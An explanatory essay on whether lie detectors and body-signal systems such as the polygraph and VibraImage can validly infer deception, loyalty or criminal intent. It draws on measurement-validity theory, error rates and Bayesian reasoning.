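# Inferring deception, loyalty and criminal propensity from body signals: how to judge whether it works

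## What the systems measure and what they claim

Psychophysiological lie detection means recording involuntary changes in a person's body, such as in sweating, pulse or pupil size, usually to infer whether they are lying, but sometimes whether they are disloyal or likely to commit a crime. The best-known instrument is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. American police forces and security agencies use it on suspects, job applicants and current staff. Newer systems use eye trackers, microphones, cameras or brain scanners instead of the polygraph's straps and electrodes, and many use software instead of an examiner to interpret the results.

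All of these devices infer a lie through a chain of steps rather than detecting it directly. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, which then advised the US government on science, sets out the chain for the polygraph, in which lying causes psychological arousal, which causes arousal in the body. Sensors record the bodily change, a scoring rule combines the readings into a number, and the number leads to a verdict. The other devices also go from mental state to bodily response, sensor reading, score and verdict, and the verdict is no more reliable than the weakest step. The review notes that polygraph examiners do not claim that the instrument measures deception directly, only that it measures responses they believe to be stronger during deception. Similarly, *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, a 2026 brain-wave study,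 describes the existing methods as aimed at by-products of deceptive behaviour.

### The signals and what controls them

Most of the signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the organs without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion or threat, and its parasympathetic branch slows it down again.

Sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands of the palms and soles. An instrument measures skin conductance by passing a small current between two electrodes; the more active the glands, the better the skin conducts. According to the National Research Council, this has been the most sensitive measure in laboratory studies of deception. But so many things set off a response that its cause in a given case is hard to isolate. Whether the instrument plots conductance or its inverse, resistance, can also change whether someone appears to react more to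 the accusing question or to the comparison question.

Both branches of the autonomic nervous system act on heart rate and blood pressure, and a reflex triggered by pressure sensors in the neck arteries constantly adjusts them. Under the same stress, some people mainly increase sympathetic activity, while others mainly reduce the parasympathetic activity that slows the heart. Mental arithmetic and painful cold both raise blood pressure, but arithmetic tends to act on the heart and cold on the blood vessels. Centres in the brainstem set the rhythm of breathing, but anyone can override them, which gives an examinee some control over the other signals. A sharp sniff reliably produces a skin-conductance response, so a person who sniffs after the comparison questions can make the reactions to the accusing ones look small.

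The pupil has two muscles, a ring that narrows it under parasympathetic control and radial fibres that widen it under sympathetic control. It constricts in bright light and when the eye focuses on something near, and it dilates with arousal or mental effort (Mathôt, *Pupillometry*, 2018). A change in pupil size recorded by an eye tracker can therefore suggest something about the mind only if lighting and viewing distance stay constant. Eye trackers also record eye movements, which are partly reflex and partly voluntary.

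The voice and face are also under both voluntary and involuntary control. Branches of the vagus nerve carry signals to the larynx from both emotional and voluntary pathways in the brain, as *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* explains, while breathing and muscle tension shape the sound. Voice stress analysers depend on a narrower theory. Muscles tremble at around 8 to 12 cycles a second, and stress supposedly shifts that frequency in the vocal muscles and therefore in speech, according to *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection*. Pitch can rise without a lie, as in one small experiment covered by *Mapping the Neurophysiological Link Between Voice and Autonomic Function*, where mental arithmetic raised both pitch and heart rate. *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* explains that an emotional and a voluntary motor network both reach the facial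 muscles, so the same movement can express a real emotion or be put on. Skin temperature, which thermal cameras record, varies with the width of blood vessels, sweating, muscle activity and metabolism, according to *Towards a Contactless Stress Classification Using Thermal Imaging*.

Brain activity is closer to thought than sweating, breathing or heart rate are. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. Researchers who test for concealed knowledge look in particular for the P300, a wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a person notices a rare or meaningful item. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* lists it with skin conductance, breathing and heart rate as a measure for that purpose. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. Both methods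 record activity in brain tissue that does many things besides lying.

For much of the twentieth century, psychophysiologists treated different bodily signals as interchangeable measures of arousal, although they knew that the measures agreed poorly with one another. Cacioppo, Tassinary and Berntson argue in *Strong Inference in Psychophysiological Science* that the psychological meaning of a response has to be inferred from the study's design, the quality of its measures and the analysis, because knowing the physiology is not enough. If they are right, better sensors alone cannot improve lie detection.

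### From blood pressure to cameras

William Moulton Marston, a graduate student at Harvard, began working on a blood-pressure test for deception in 1915. According to their son, Marston got the idea from his wife Elizabeth, who had noticed that her blood pressure seemed to rise when she was angry or excited. In 1917 he proposed the method as a way of catching spies to a wartime committee of the National Research Council, which recounts this history in an appendix. He cabled the committee "remarkable results" from thirty tests. John Shepard, who led the review of the proposal, thought sweating and blood-vessel reactions might be more sensitive indicators than blood pressure, but that no one could judge an individual case because too many different circumstances would produce the same reaction. Marston later reported correct verdicts in 97 of 100 criminal cases in Boston, but the value of that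 figure depends on how he knew who had lied.

The blood-pressure test reached the courts in the murder trial of a man named Frye in Washington. Frye had confessed and then withdrawn his confession. Marston tested him in jail and believed his claim of innocence, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence. In 1923 the appeals court upheld the refusal. It ruled that a scientific technique must have won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that the blood-pressure test had not. This standard depended on the opinion of physiologists and psychologists, and did not require anyone to show how often the test was wrong. The *Frye* rule dominated the treatment of scientific evidence in American courts for seventy years. In 1993 the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision required federal judges to assess for themselves whether the basis of expert evidence is reliable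 and valid.

John Larson built a prototype of the multichannel polygraph in 1921. He published his research and doubted that the results belonged in court. His rival, Leonarde Keeler, patented a machine, controlled who could buy it and looked for customers in business and government. From 1946 Keeler tested all 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear facility, at hiring, during employment and on departure. Many of them lost their jobs because of the programme, which ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion. It extended the polygraph's use from suspects in a known crime to employees at a workplace where nobody had identified a crime.

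More recent systems use contactless sensors, which take readings at a distance but lose some precision. *Thermal Imaging for Contactless Cardiorespiratory and Sudomotor Response Monitoring* (Álvarez Casado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared thermal video of drivers' faces in a simulator, shot from about 1.2 metres, with readings from sensors on their bodies over 31 sessions. The best fixed method had an average correlation of 0.40 with skin conductance at the palm, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even this figure overstates the agreement, because the researchers also counted a trace that moved in the opposite direction as agreeing. Breathing rate was off by 3.1 breaths a minute on average and heart rate by 13.8 beats a minute, an error that could easily hide the effect of a single question. The camera took only 7.5 frames a second, which accounts for part of the heart-rate error,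 and the researchers wanted to monitor machine operators, not detect deception. Still, the study shows that a system can fail at the measurement stage, before anyone infers a person's state of mind.

Machine learning changes the scoring. A polygraph examiner traditionally rates each comparison between reactions from +3 to −3 and adds up the ratings. A learning algorithm starts instead from recordings that already carry a label, "truth" or "lie", and fits a rule that reproduces the labels. *Artificial neural network models*, for example, trained a network to separate truths from lies in an interactive game, using near-infrared light to follow blood flow in the brain. The two developments are now converging. A research competition, *SVC 2026* (2026), pairs deception detection with remote physiological measurement, and the Pentagon wants $30.3 million for an AI lie detector that reads the body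 from afar, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reported, although the agency responsible has since said that its current research excludes facial and vocal analysis, according to Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*

### A lie, an attitude, a future act

The same recording can support very different verdicts, and some of them require much more to be true than others.

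When a safe was emptied on Friday and a suspect denies doing it, a verdict of "deceptive" is right if the suspect knowingly gave a false answer. The system has only to identify correctly the source of a reaction that lasted a few seconds. Investigators may never find out what happened, but everyone understands what the verdict means. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this with security screening, where there is no known incident and the questions have to be general. Employees asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may be unsure what counts, and some may believe they are lying when their answer is factually true.

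A verdict of "disloyal" requires an even larger inference. The sensors record passing states such as fear and surprise, but loyalty, if a test could find it at all, is a lasting trait. To infer disloyalty from a reaction, the system has to be right that the reaction came from the person's attitude rather than from discomfort with the question, and that the attitude will persist over time and in other company.

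A forecast of crime or betrayal can't be checked when it is made, because the predicted act hasn't happened yet. According to the National Research Council, polygraph tests of job applicants rest on the extra assumption that someone who is deceptive about certain past acts is at risk of committing different acts in the future. That may be true, but the council's committee found no plausible theory in the polygraph literature, and no appropriate evidence, linking, say, past drug use to the later disclosure of secrets. The committee also warned against applying accuracy figures from one use of the polygraph to another. Nearly all the research it could find concerned specific events, and even the best of that research may have no bearing on screening.

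### How to count the errors

Checking any of these claims requires ground truth, meaning knowledge of the facts from a source other than the test. Suppose 200 people deny stealing, a hidden camera shows that 100 of them did, and all 200 then take a test.

| | Took the money | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Test result: deceptive** | 80 | 30 (false positives) |
| **Test result: truthful** | 20 (false negatives) | 70 |

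Sensitivity is the share of thieves the test flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of innocent people it clears, here 70%. The test produces a score, and both numbers depend on the threshold someone chooses for counting a score as deceptive. Raising the threshold clears more innocent people but misses more thieves.

The National Research Council shows how the choice of threshold changes the results of a single hypothetical test. At a balanced threshold, the test classifies 72.5% of liars and 72.5% of truthful people correctly. A "friendly" threshold flags only 12% of truthful people but catches just half of the liars, while a "suspicious" one catches 88% of the liars but flags half of the truthful people. Where to put the threshold is a policy choice, and the committee found little awareness of this among the agencies it spoke to. A vendor's figure for sensitivity (the share of liars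 caught) is almost useless without the specificity (the share of truthful people cleared), because a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

Researchers use the AUC to compare tests without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. If three liars score 9, 6 and 4 and three truthful people score 7, 3 and 2, the liar scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The council's hypothetical test has an AUC of 0.8. The AUC is not the probability that a flagged person is guilty, which also depends on the proportion of the group that is guilty.

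Unaided human judgment is a low standard for comparison. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they tended to believe what they heard. A machine that is right 60% of the time would be more accurate than these judges but still wrong about two people in five.

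Developers can also offer evidence of reliability, which means that a test gives the same result when the same person takes it again or when a second scorer reads the same chart. A test needs reliability, since results that change from one day to the next cannot all be right, but reliability does not show validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A truthful employee who dreads being disbelieved may react strongly to the accusing question on Monday and again on Thursday, and two examiners may both wrongly conclude from the chart that the employee is lying. Software produces agreement even more easily, because a fixed scoring program will normally return the same score every time it processes the same recording, whatever caused the reaction.

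The National Research Council illustrates reliability and validity with an airport X-ray machine. Getting the same image when a bag passes through twice shows that the machine is reliable. Testing whether it detects weapons requires bags whose contents are already known, and this is a test of criterion validity, or accuracy. Physicists also understand how different materials register in an X-ray image, so there is reason to expect the machine to work on objects that nobody has yet tried to smuggle through it. This further support from a tested theory of why the measurement works is called construct validity.

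## Define the trait so that the claim can fail

Airport staff can open a bag to check whether an X-ray machine correctly detected a knife, but nobody can directly observe loyalty, aggressiveness or criminal intent. Psychologists call such an unobservable quality a construct, and they have disagreed since the 1950s about what justifies saying that a test measures one. The tester has to define the construct on any of their accounts, because nobody can check a claim about an undefined quality.

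### What makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl gave the classic answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). The two psychologists had served on an American committee that was deciding what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests can be checked against an obvious outside fact, such as later success in a job. Cronbach and Meehl proposed a different kind of evidence for personality tests, which usually have no such fact to match.

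They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester claims only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough evidence. If the tester claims to measure proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. The anxiety interpretation is now well supported, because a theory of anxiety predicts the three additional correlations and gives no reason to expect a correlation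 with class or career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe. At least some of the laws have to involve observations, and the steps of inference have to be public. Otherwise, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

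When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong or the experiment may have been badly designed. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to respond by changing the theory. But that redefines the construct, and the new version needs fresh data because anyone can adjust a theory to fit existing results. They also wanted researchers to state the degree of validity rather than just call a test "valid". If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation would apply to a deception score that correlated with ordinary nervousness.

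Many psychology researchers, like makers of lie detectors, fall short of this demanding standard. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow the 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a procedure in which the researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity). Many published tests failed. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with an honesty score from a word-association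 test. This suggests that children who like a classmate rate that classmate well on everything, so the ratings alone are poor evidence that honest children are polite.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, correlations of any size are not enough, so researchers should study how the attribute affects the score instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

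The official American *Standards* for testing, which three professional associations publish and last revised in 2014, instead define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends combining interpretation and use in one concept because testers design a test for a particular context and should validate it for that context. On this view, the claim that "the polygraph is valid" is incomplete without a stated use.

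### Where the theorists would disagree about a lie detector

Suppose an agency gives its staff a polygraph test for disloyalty, and later investigations show that the disloyal employees reacted more strongly than the others. Suppose also that they did so only because most of them were recent recruits, who are nervous around examiners.

Borsboom and colleagues would have to call the test invalid no matter how high the correlation, because differences in loyalty did not produce the differences in scores. Campbell and Fiske's procedure would reveal the problem only if someone had also measured nervousness. Cronbach and Meehl would test a further prediction, such as that a disloyal veteran should react more than a loyal recruit, and find that it fails. Under the *Standards*, the agency could perhaps defend a narrow use, such as deciding which current employees to interview first, but it would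 have no support for calling any of them disloyal or for testing applicants.

The disagreement is different for a single lie. An experimenter can instruct a random half of the participants to lie and show that lying raises the scores, which is the causal link that Borsboom and colleagues require. The same test could still lack discriminant validity if the fear of being disbelieved raised truthful people's scores just as much.

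Theorists also disagree about whether strong evidence can make a false interpretation valid. Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, holds that validity depends on how well the evidence supports the claims a tester makes. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* objects that eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence that they were measuring phlogiston, a substance they believed burning things gave off, but phlogiston does not exist. An agency could similarly collect decades of consistent scores for a "disposition to deceive" that no one has.

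Kane's account better describes the decision whether to buy a system, because the buyer has only the evidence to go on. But the causal account is a better guide to what evidence to ask for. The accidental test of disloyalty would stop working as soon as the agency's recruits settled in, and only a study of why the employees reacted could have shown this in advance.

### Eighty-five successes or eighty-five false alarms

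The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, has screened staff with a polygraph examination called the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. Its questions cover spying, sabotage, giving classified information to unauthorised people and unauthorised contact with foreigners. Officials told the National Research Council's committee that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested had shown a "significant response" and needed more recordings or a repeat test. All 85 then admitted to minor infractions, and the department cleared them.

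Whether this is a good result depends on what the test was for. Officials repeatedly told the committee that the programme was meant to find serious security breaches, not lapses such as leaving a secure computer on during a short absence or what examiners called "pillow talk". On that definition all 85 were false alarms, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. Yet some representatives of the programme considered it highly accurate because every person who reacted had something to admit, which would make all 85 successes if the target was any infraction, however small.

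But widening the target also adds offenders whom the test missed. The committee heard many times that minor infractions are close to universal among people with security clearances. If 80% of the 1,915 people who did not react had committed one, the test missed 1,532 offenders and caught 85, a sensitivity of about 5%. The department's examiners avoided this conclusion by switching definitions. They seemed to count pillow talk as an offense only in people who had reacted, so people who had done the same thing but had not reacted counted as correctly cleared.

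| What the test is supposed to find | The 85 who reacted | The 1,915 who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches only | 85 false alarms | Correct, unless someone hid a serious breach |
| Any infraction (if 80% of non-reactors had one) | 85 correct | 1,532 missed, 383 correct |
| Whichever definition suits the result | 85 correct | 1,915 correct |

Using the bottom row's counting method, the examiners would have reported perfect accuracy even if the machine had picked 85 people at random, as long as each confessed to something small.

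A comparison group would have shown whether the reactions were informative. The National Research Council suggests interrogating some people who did not react as though they had reacted. If 95 out of 100 of them also admitted to an infraction, the department could have learned almost as much by questioning people without regard to their charts. If only 10 did, the reactions were a sign that people had more to confess. Without that group, 85 admissions out of 85 could come from a very good test or a useless one. The committee found no clear and stable agreement on what polygraph screening was meant to detect, either in general or within any single organisation that used it on its staff.

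A test result can be defined as loosely as the test's target. The FBI told the committee that it might reject an applicant for admitting to a felony during the examination, for mentioning something missing from the application form, for seeming to try to distort the readings, or for the score on the chart. Only the score clearly depends on the body's responses. If an accuracy figure for "the polygraph" included the other grounds, it would partly measure how well examiners ask questions.

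### VibraImage

Viktor Minkin, a Russian biometrics specialist, has developed VibraImage since about 2000 through the company ELSYS. The software analyses a short video of a person's head. Muscles and blood flow keep the head and neck in constant, nearly invisible motion. The software measures this motion and converts it into scores for twelve qualities, including aggression, stress, charm, neuroticism and suspiciousness. The suspiciousness score combines the scores for tension, aggression and stress.

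*Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020) is the most detailed outside study of the system. James Wright, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, visited the company's Japanese affiliate in 2019 and took the test. The normal range for aggression was 20 to 50, and Wright scored 52.4. "Probably you yourself didn't know this, but you're a very aggressive person," the director told Wright, then added "potentially". It is hard to say what Wright could have done to prove the director wrong. A calm temperament would fit the result because the aggression was only potential, and disagreeing would fit because Wright might not know about it. The company had not chosen between the two meanings of aggressiveness that Cronbach and Meehl distinguished.

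By 2020, security staff had used the system at the 2014 and 2018 Winter Olympics and the 2018 World Cup. In Japan, the electronics company NEC used it to vet staff at nuclear power stations, and ALSOK, a large security firm, used it to look for suspicious people at events including the 2016 G7 summit. Chinese police forces had certified it for their own use. In a brochure, the Japanese affiliate also recommended it for finding out how employees really feel about their company and for learning "the risk of hiring persons who might commit a crime".

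Minkin tries to explain how head movement could carry so much information. He notes that the vestibular system, which includes parts of the inner ear and keeps the body balanced, is linked to some psychological disorders. From this he infers a "vestibulo-emotional reflex" that ties small head movements to emotional and mental states. He adds a "thermodynamic model of emotions", in which each state uses a characteristic amount of muscular energy. The starting point is reasonable, since a frightened person may well hold the head differently. But according to Wright, the 2008 article that introduced the reflex describes the technology without presenting evidence that the reflex exists. Even if it does exist, no one has published a reason why one intensity of movement should indicate aggression and another charm.

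Wright searched Google Scholar in January 2020 and found 287 items that mentioned the system. People with a commercial interest in it had written a large proportion of them, and 41 came from two conferences that the company had organised. Many of the papers assumed that the system works and interpreted its scores. Only one paper by the makers, by Minkin in 2019, directly addressed accuracy. It compared measurements of head movement from different versions of the software and found little error. Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between measurements made by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. Two versions of one program are about as similar as methods can be, so Minkin's result is evidence only of reliability.

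The evidence from police and security work has the same weakness as the Department of Energy's 85 cases. A conference paper on a trial by a Chinese police university in 2016 and 2017 reported successes but gave no detailed figures for false alarms or misses. The company's marketing material cites 95% accuracy at the Sochi Olympics, with 1,000 inspectors and 3 million visitors a month. According to Biometric Update's *Shake your head all you want*, most of the people caught had unspecified contraband or no ticket, and it is unclear whether inspectors had used VibraImage to pick them out. A missing ticket is not an emotion or a violent intention. The 95% figure would be meaningful only if the company also reported how many of the visitors the system did not flag had no ticket.

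Researchers at Kagawa University in Japan, who had no apparent commercial tie to the company, tested convergent validity by comparing VibraImage scores with results from established psychological questionnaires. They found almost no statistically significant correlations and concluded in 2018 that they could not tell what the scores measure. They added, in Wright's translation, "We cannot say that the possibility of detecting a suspect is zero."

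Minkin could reply that the questionnaires are at fault, since they record only what people know and are willing to admit. New instruments do sometimes become more trusted than the standard by which they were first judged. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which was first judged against the sense of touch, though nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. But the thermometer at first roughly agreed with what people felt. Different observers also got the same readings from it, it gave nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material, and physicists eventually found a theory that explained why it worked. VibraImage's readings may agree with one another, but in the Kagawa comparison they did not agree even roughly with older measures, and no evidence comparable to the melting points has made up for that.

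The claim may still be true, but the burden of proof is on the seller. Cronbach and Meehl wanted publishers to report a negative result from a proper study as a "stop sign" against using the test until someone has reconciled it with the construct. Until then, they wrote, a user is not justified in basing final decisions on it.

### When every outcome fits

South Korean police have worked with universities on using VibraImage as a contactless lie detector. That use is easy to test, because a researcher can arrange for people to tell known lies. Other claims about VibraImage leave nothing to test. Minkin and a colleague, Yana Nikolaenko, gave a written test to groups they labelled "drinkers", "criminals" and "lawyers", while the software recorded "unconscious" responses to the same questions. Wright reports that they took the differences between the two sets of answers as a sign that the system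 reveals what people hide, although the data looked random. They suggested that the method could identify people who intend to commit crimes, if one assumes that the pattern "accurately reflects the hidden information", but the study needed to establish that assumption.

Richter and Slade (2017), in *Interpretation of Physiological Indicators of Motivation*, warn psychologists against this kind of circular reasoning and advise them to define the mental state separately from the hypotheses under test. In the study of drinkers, criminals and lawyers, the head movements both defined the unconscious answer and served as evidence that it existed. The makers took differences between the written and unconscious answers as a sign that the system had uncovered a secret. If the answers had matched, they could have said that the system agreed with an established method, so either result could be taken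 as support for it.

Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it rules something out. A claim that fits every result can't gain support from any of them, because evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a developer predicts that half of the people the software flags at a stadium gate will be carrying something forbidden, when 2% of the crowd are. Finding a knife on a flagged person then multiplies the odds on the developer's claim by 25 (0.50 divided by 0.02), compared with the possibility that the software flags people at random. Finding nothing roughly halves them (0.50 divided by 0.98). Now suppose the developer will explain an empty pocket by saying that the man was planning something for another day. The prediction has become "he will have a knife or he will not",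 which has a probability of 1 whether the software works or not, so no number of searches can change the odds.

The developer has to say beforehand which results would count against the system, and has to collect new data after any change to the claim. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, and one bad result does not necessarily refute a good theory, since the experiment may have been faulty.

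The most common way to avoid that commitment is to redefine the target, which can happen without any dishonesty. Inspectors who look for terrorists but find people without tickets will naturally feel that the system is finding something. The remedy is to write down the target and the rule for counting successes before the first test.

Intentions that nobody acts on are harder to verify. If the software flags someone who then does nothing, that person may never have meant any harm, or may have lost courage on seeing the guards. Wright notes the same difficulty with forecasts of future behaviour and with hidden loyalties, which Minkin and Nikolaenko called "a very specific technical problem that has a unique solution". A researcher can avoid the difficulty only by testing intentions that can be checked against independent evidence, such as an intention the researcher has assigned to the participant,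 or an intention to commit an act that the participant will have an opportunity to commit by a certain date.

Secrecy about algorithms protects a claim in a different way. An employee of the Japanese affiliate told Wright that the makers had trained the software on examinations of about 100,000 people in the Soviet Union. Minkin's publications on VibraImage do not mention these data, and the affiliate later wrote that the details remain undisclosed. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, a claim is unsubstantiated until the evidence for it is public, so the 100,000 examinations do not count as support. Minkin rejects the charge of secrecy. Wright summarised the criticisms in The Conversation, and Minkin said in a statement to the publication that the system is not AI and rests on "transparent equations for emotions calculations". He has also published a technical response.

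That kind of openness would be welcome, but it would not settle the question, because an equation can show exactly how a head movement becomes a score of 52.4 without giving any reason to call that score aggression. Outsiders can test a program even if it is secret, by running it on recordings of people about whom they already know the truth. They need the developer to freeze the version and threshold first, so that nobody can later blame a failure on the wrong settings.

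### A vague claim made testable

Take the claim that VibraImage "detects suspicious people". It does not specify what makes a person suspicious, how many such people the software will miss or how many others it will flag. A developer who wanted to take a risk could say this instead:

> A named version of the software, with its threshold fixed in advance, will analyse ten seconds of video of each of 600 adults as they walk towards a security gate. Half of them, chosen at random, will be hiding a dummy weapon on the researchers' instructions. The software will flag at least 70% of the carriers and at most 10% of the others. It will also flag at most 10% of the non-carriers whom staff have told to expect a search.

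The warning about a search is meant to make some innocent people nervous, so that software that only detects nervousness will fail. The numbers are negotiable, and an airport might want stricter ones. The new claim is also much narrower than the old one, because hiding an object for a researcher is not the same as planning an attack. Even if the software succeeded, the larger claim would still need testing. But if it caught only 40% of the carriers, or flagged a quarter of the others, the new claim would be false, even if every non-carrier it flagged later admitted to having once travelled without a ticket.

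## Check whether the body signal points to one mental state

An experimenter who tells people to lie and finds that their palms sweat more has learned something about the effects of lying. A polygraph examiner has to work backwards from the sweat to its cause, and lying is only one possible cause. Even if a developer has defined deception precisely, a test for it fails if truthful people often give the same signal for other reasons.

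### From the lie to the signal and back

Sensitivity is the probability of a signal given a lie, written P(signal | lie). Anyone who has to act on a test result needs the reverse, the probability of a lie given the signal. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(lie | signal) = P(signal | lie) × P(lie) ÷ P(signal)

P(lie) is the share of the group who are lying. P(signal) is the share of the whole group who react for any reason, so the more often truthful people react, the weaker a reaction is as evidence of lying.

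Suppose an examiner asks 200 employees about missing money, and 100 of them are lying. The polygraph registers a strong reaction in 80 of the liars. It also registers one in 10% of the truthful employees who are calm, and in 80% of the truthful employees who fear that the examiner won't believe them. How well the test identifies liars therefore depends on how many truthful employees are afraid.

| Truthful employees who fear disbelief | Truthful employees who react | Liars who react | Chance that a person who reacts is lying |
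|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80 | 89% |
| 30 of 100 | 31 | 80 | 72% |
| All 100 | 80 | 80 | 50% |

In the bottom row, a reaction gives no information about who is lying, because half of those who react are liars and so is half of the whole group. A study that reported only the share of liars caught would still give 80% for every row. A more sensitive electrode would not help, because the frightened employees really are sweating. The two probabilities differ even more when liars are rare, like spies on the staff of a weapons laboratory.

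Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the chance that an innocent person would fail a test with the chance that a person who failed is innocent. According to the National Research Council, at least one court has overturned a jury's decision because of this mistake. The council's committee also looked for research on what makes truthful people produce records that examiners judge deceptive. By 2003 it had found very little, so the number the table depends on was largely unknown.

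### Outcomes, concomitants, markers and invariants

In 1990 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Louis Tassinary sorted the links between bodily signals and mental states into four classes, based on whether one mental state or several can produce the signal and whether the link holds in one kind of situation or in all. Richter and Slade set out the evidence each class requires, and the last column below applies their requirements to lying.

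| Class | States that produce the signal | Where the link holds | Evidence that a signal of lying would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Possibly several | One setting | In one experiment, people show it more when they lie |
| Concomitant | Several | All settings | It also rises with rehearsed and spontaneous lies, small and serious ones, in many kinds of people |
| Marker | One | One setting | In that setting, fear, anger, surprise and mental effort do not produce it |
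| Invariant | One | All settings | No other state produces it anywhere |

Richter and Slade illustrate the classes with the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. In one experiment it grew more active as a leg exercise became harder, which makes its activity an outcome of effort. If the same happened in many other kinds of task, its activity would be a concomitant. But mood also affects the muscle, so its activity can't be an invariant of effort, or a marker of effort in any setting where mood affects it.

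Testing more liars in more places can show that a signal is a concomitant rather than just an outcome, but it can't show that the signal is a marker. For that, researchers have to study truthful people who are frightened, angry or thinking hard, and find that the signal does not change. Richter and Slade point out that such studies are dull to run and hard to fund because success means finding no effect. They knew of no bodily measure that had met this standard for any state related to motivation. They give the example of a car that slows down when its sensors indicate that the driver is distracted. If the sensors rely on a signal that is only an outcome or concomitant of distraction, the car may also brake when the driver reacts to a passenger's joke.

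A strict marker may be impossible to prove because nobody can test every mental state, but a buyer does not have to insist on one. The polygraph in the top row of the employee example is useful even though a tenth of calm, truthful people react. However, the buyer needs to know how often truthful people react when they are under as much pressure as the liars, and a study that compares frightened liars with relaxed volunteers does not measure that.

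### Does lying cause arousal, and arousal the signal?

The National Research Council's committee examined the support for two assumptions behind the polygraph, that lying leads to psychological arousal and that arousal leads to the bodily reaction.

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why lying should cause physical arousal. The urge to deny the truth may conflict with a lifelong habit of answering honestly, a question about the crime may bring back some of the emotion of committing it, or liars may fear punishment. These explanations are plausible, but they also predict reactions in some truthful people. A witness to a murder may react to the memory of the violence. Someone the police once wrongly accused may react to any accusation, and expecting to be disbelieved could produce much the same response as expecting to be caught. The committee found no studies that tested these theories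 against one another.

A card test that Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman reported in 1967 suggests that the lie itself may not matter much to the body's reaction. People picked an item from a set and then answered questions about every item. The chosen item produced a distinctive reaction both when they denied picking anything, which made their answer about it their only lie, and when they claimed to have picked everything, which made it their only true answer. In that test, the reaction depended on the item's importance to the person rather than on lying. Tests that look for recognition instead of deception rely on reactions of this kind.

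The second link, from arousal to the body, assumes that the signs of arousal rise together, but they correlate only weakly. This assumption follows from the physiologist Walter Cannon's proposal in the 1920s that in an emergency the whole sympathetic nervous system discharges at once to prepare the body to fight or flee. In some tasks, however, a person's heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions. Even during panic attacks, sympathetic activity can increase in some parts of the body and not in others. A scoring system that adds up sweating, breathing and blood pressure as if they measured one quantity therefore corresponds only loosely to any mental state, and more loosely for some people than for others.

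Even a signal that follows arousal doesn't identify the feeling. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, skin conductance and pupil size reflect how strong an emotion is more than whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Relief could therefore look much like dread on these measures.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that the accusing questions do not upset truthful people more than the comparison questions do. The committee doubted this. A loyal weapons scientist may well react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to "Have you ever taken something that did not belong to you?" No one running a mock-crime study had reported independent evidence that truthful people find the two kinds of question equally stimulating.

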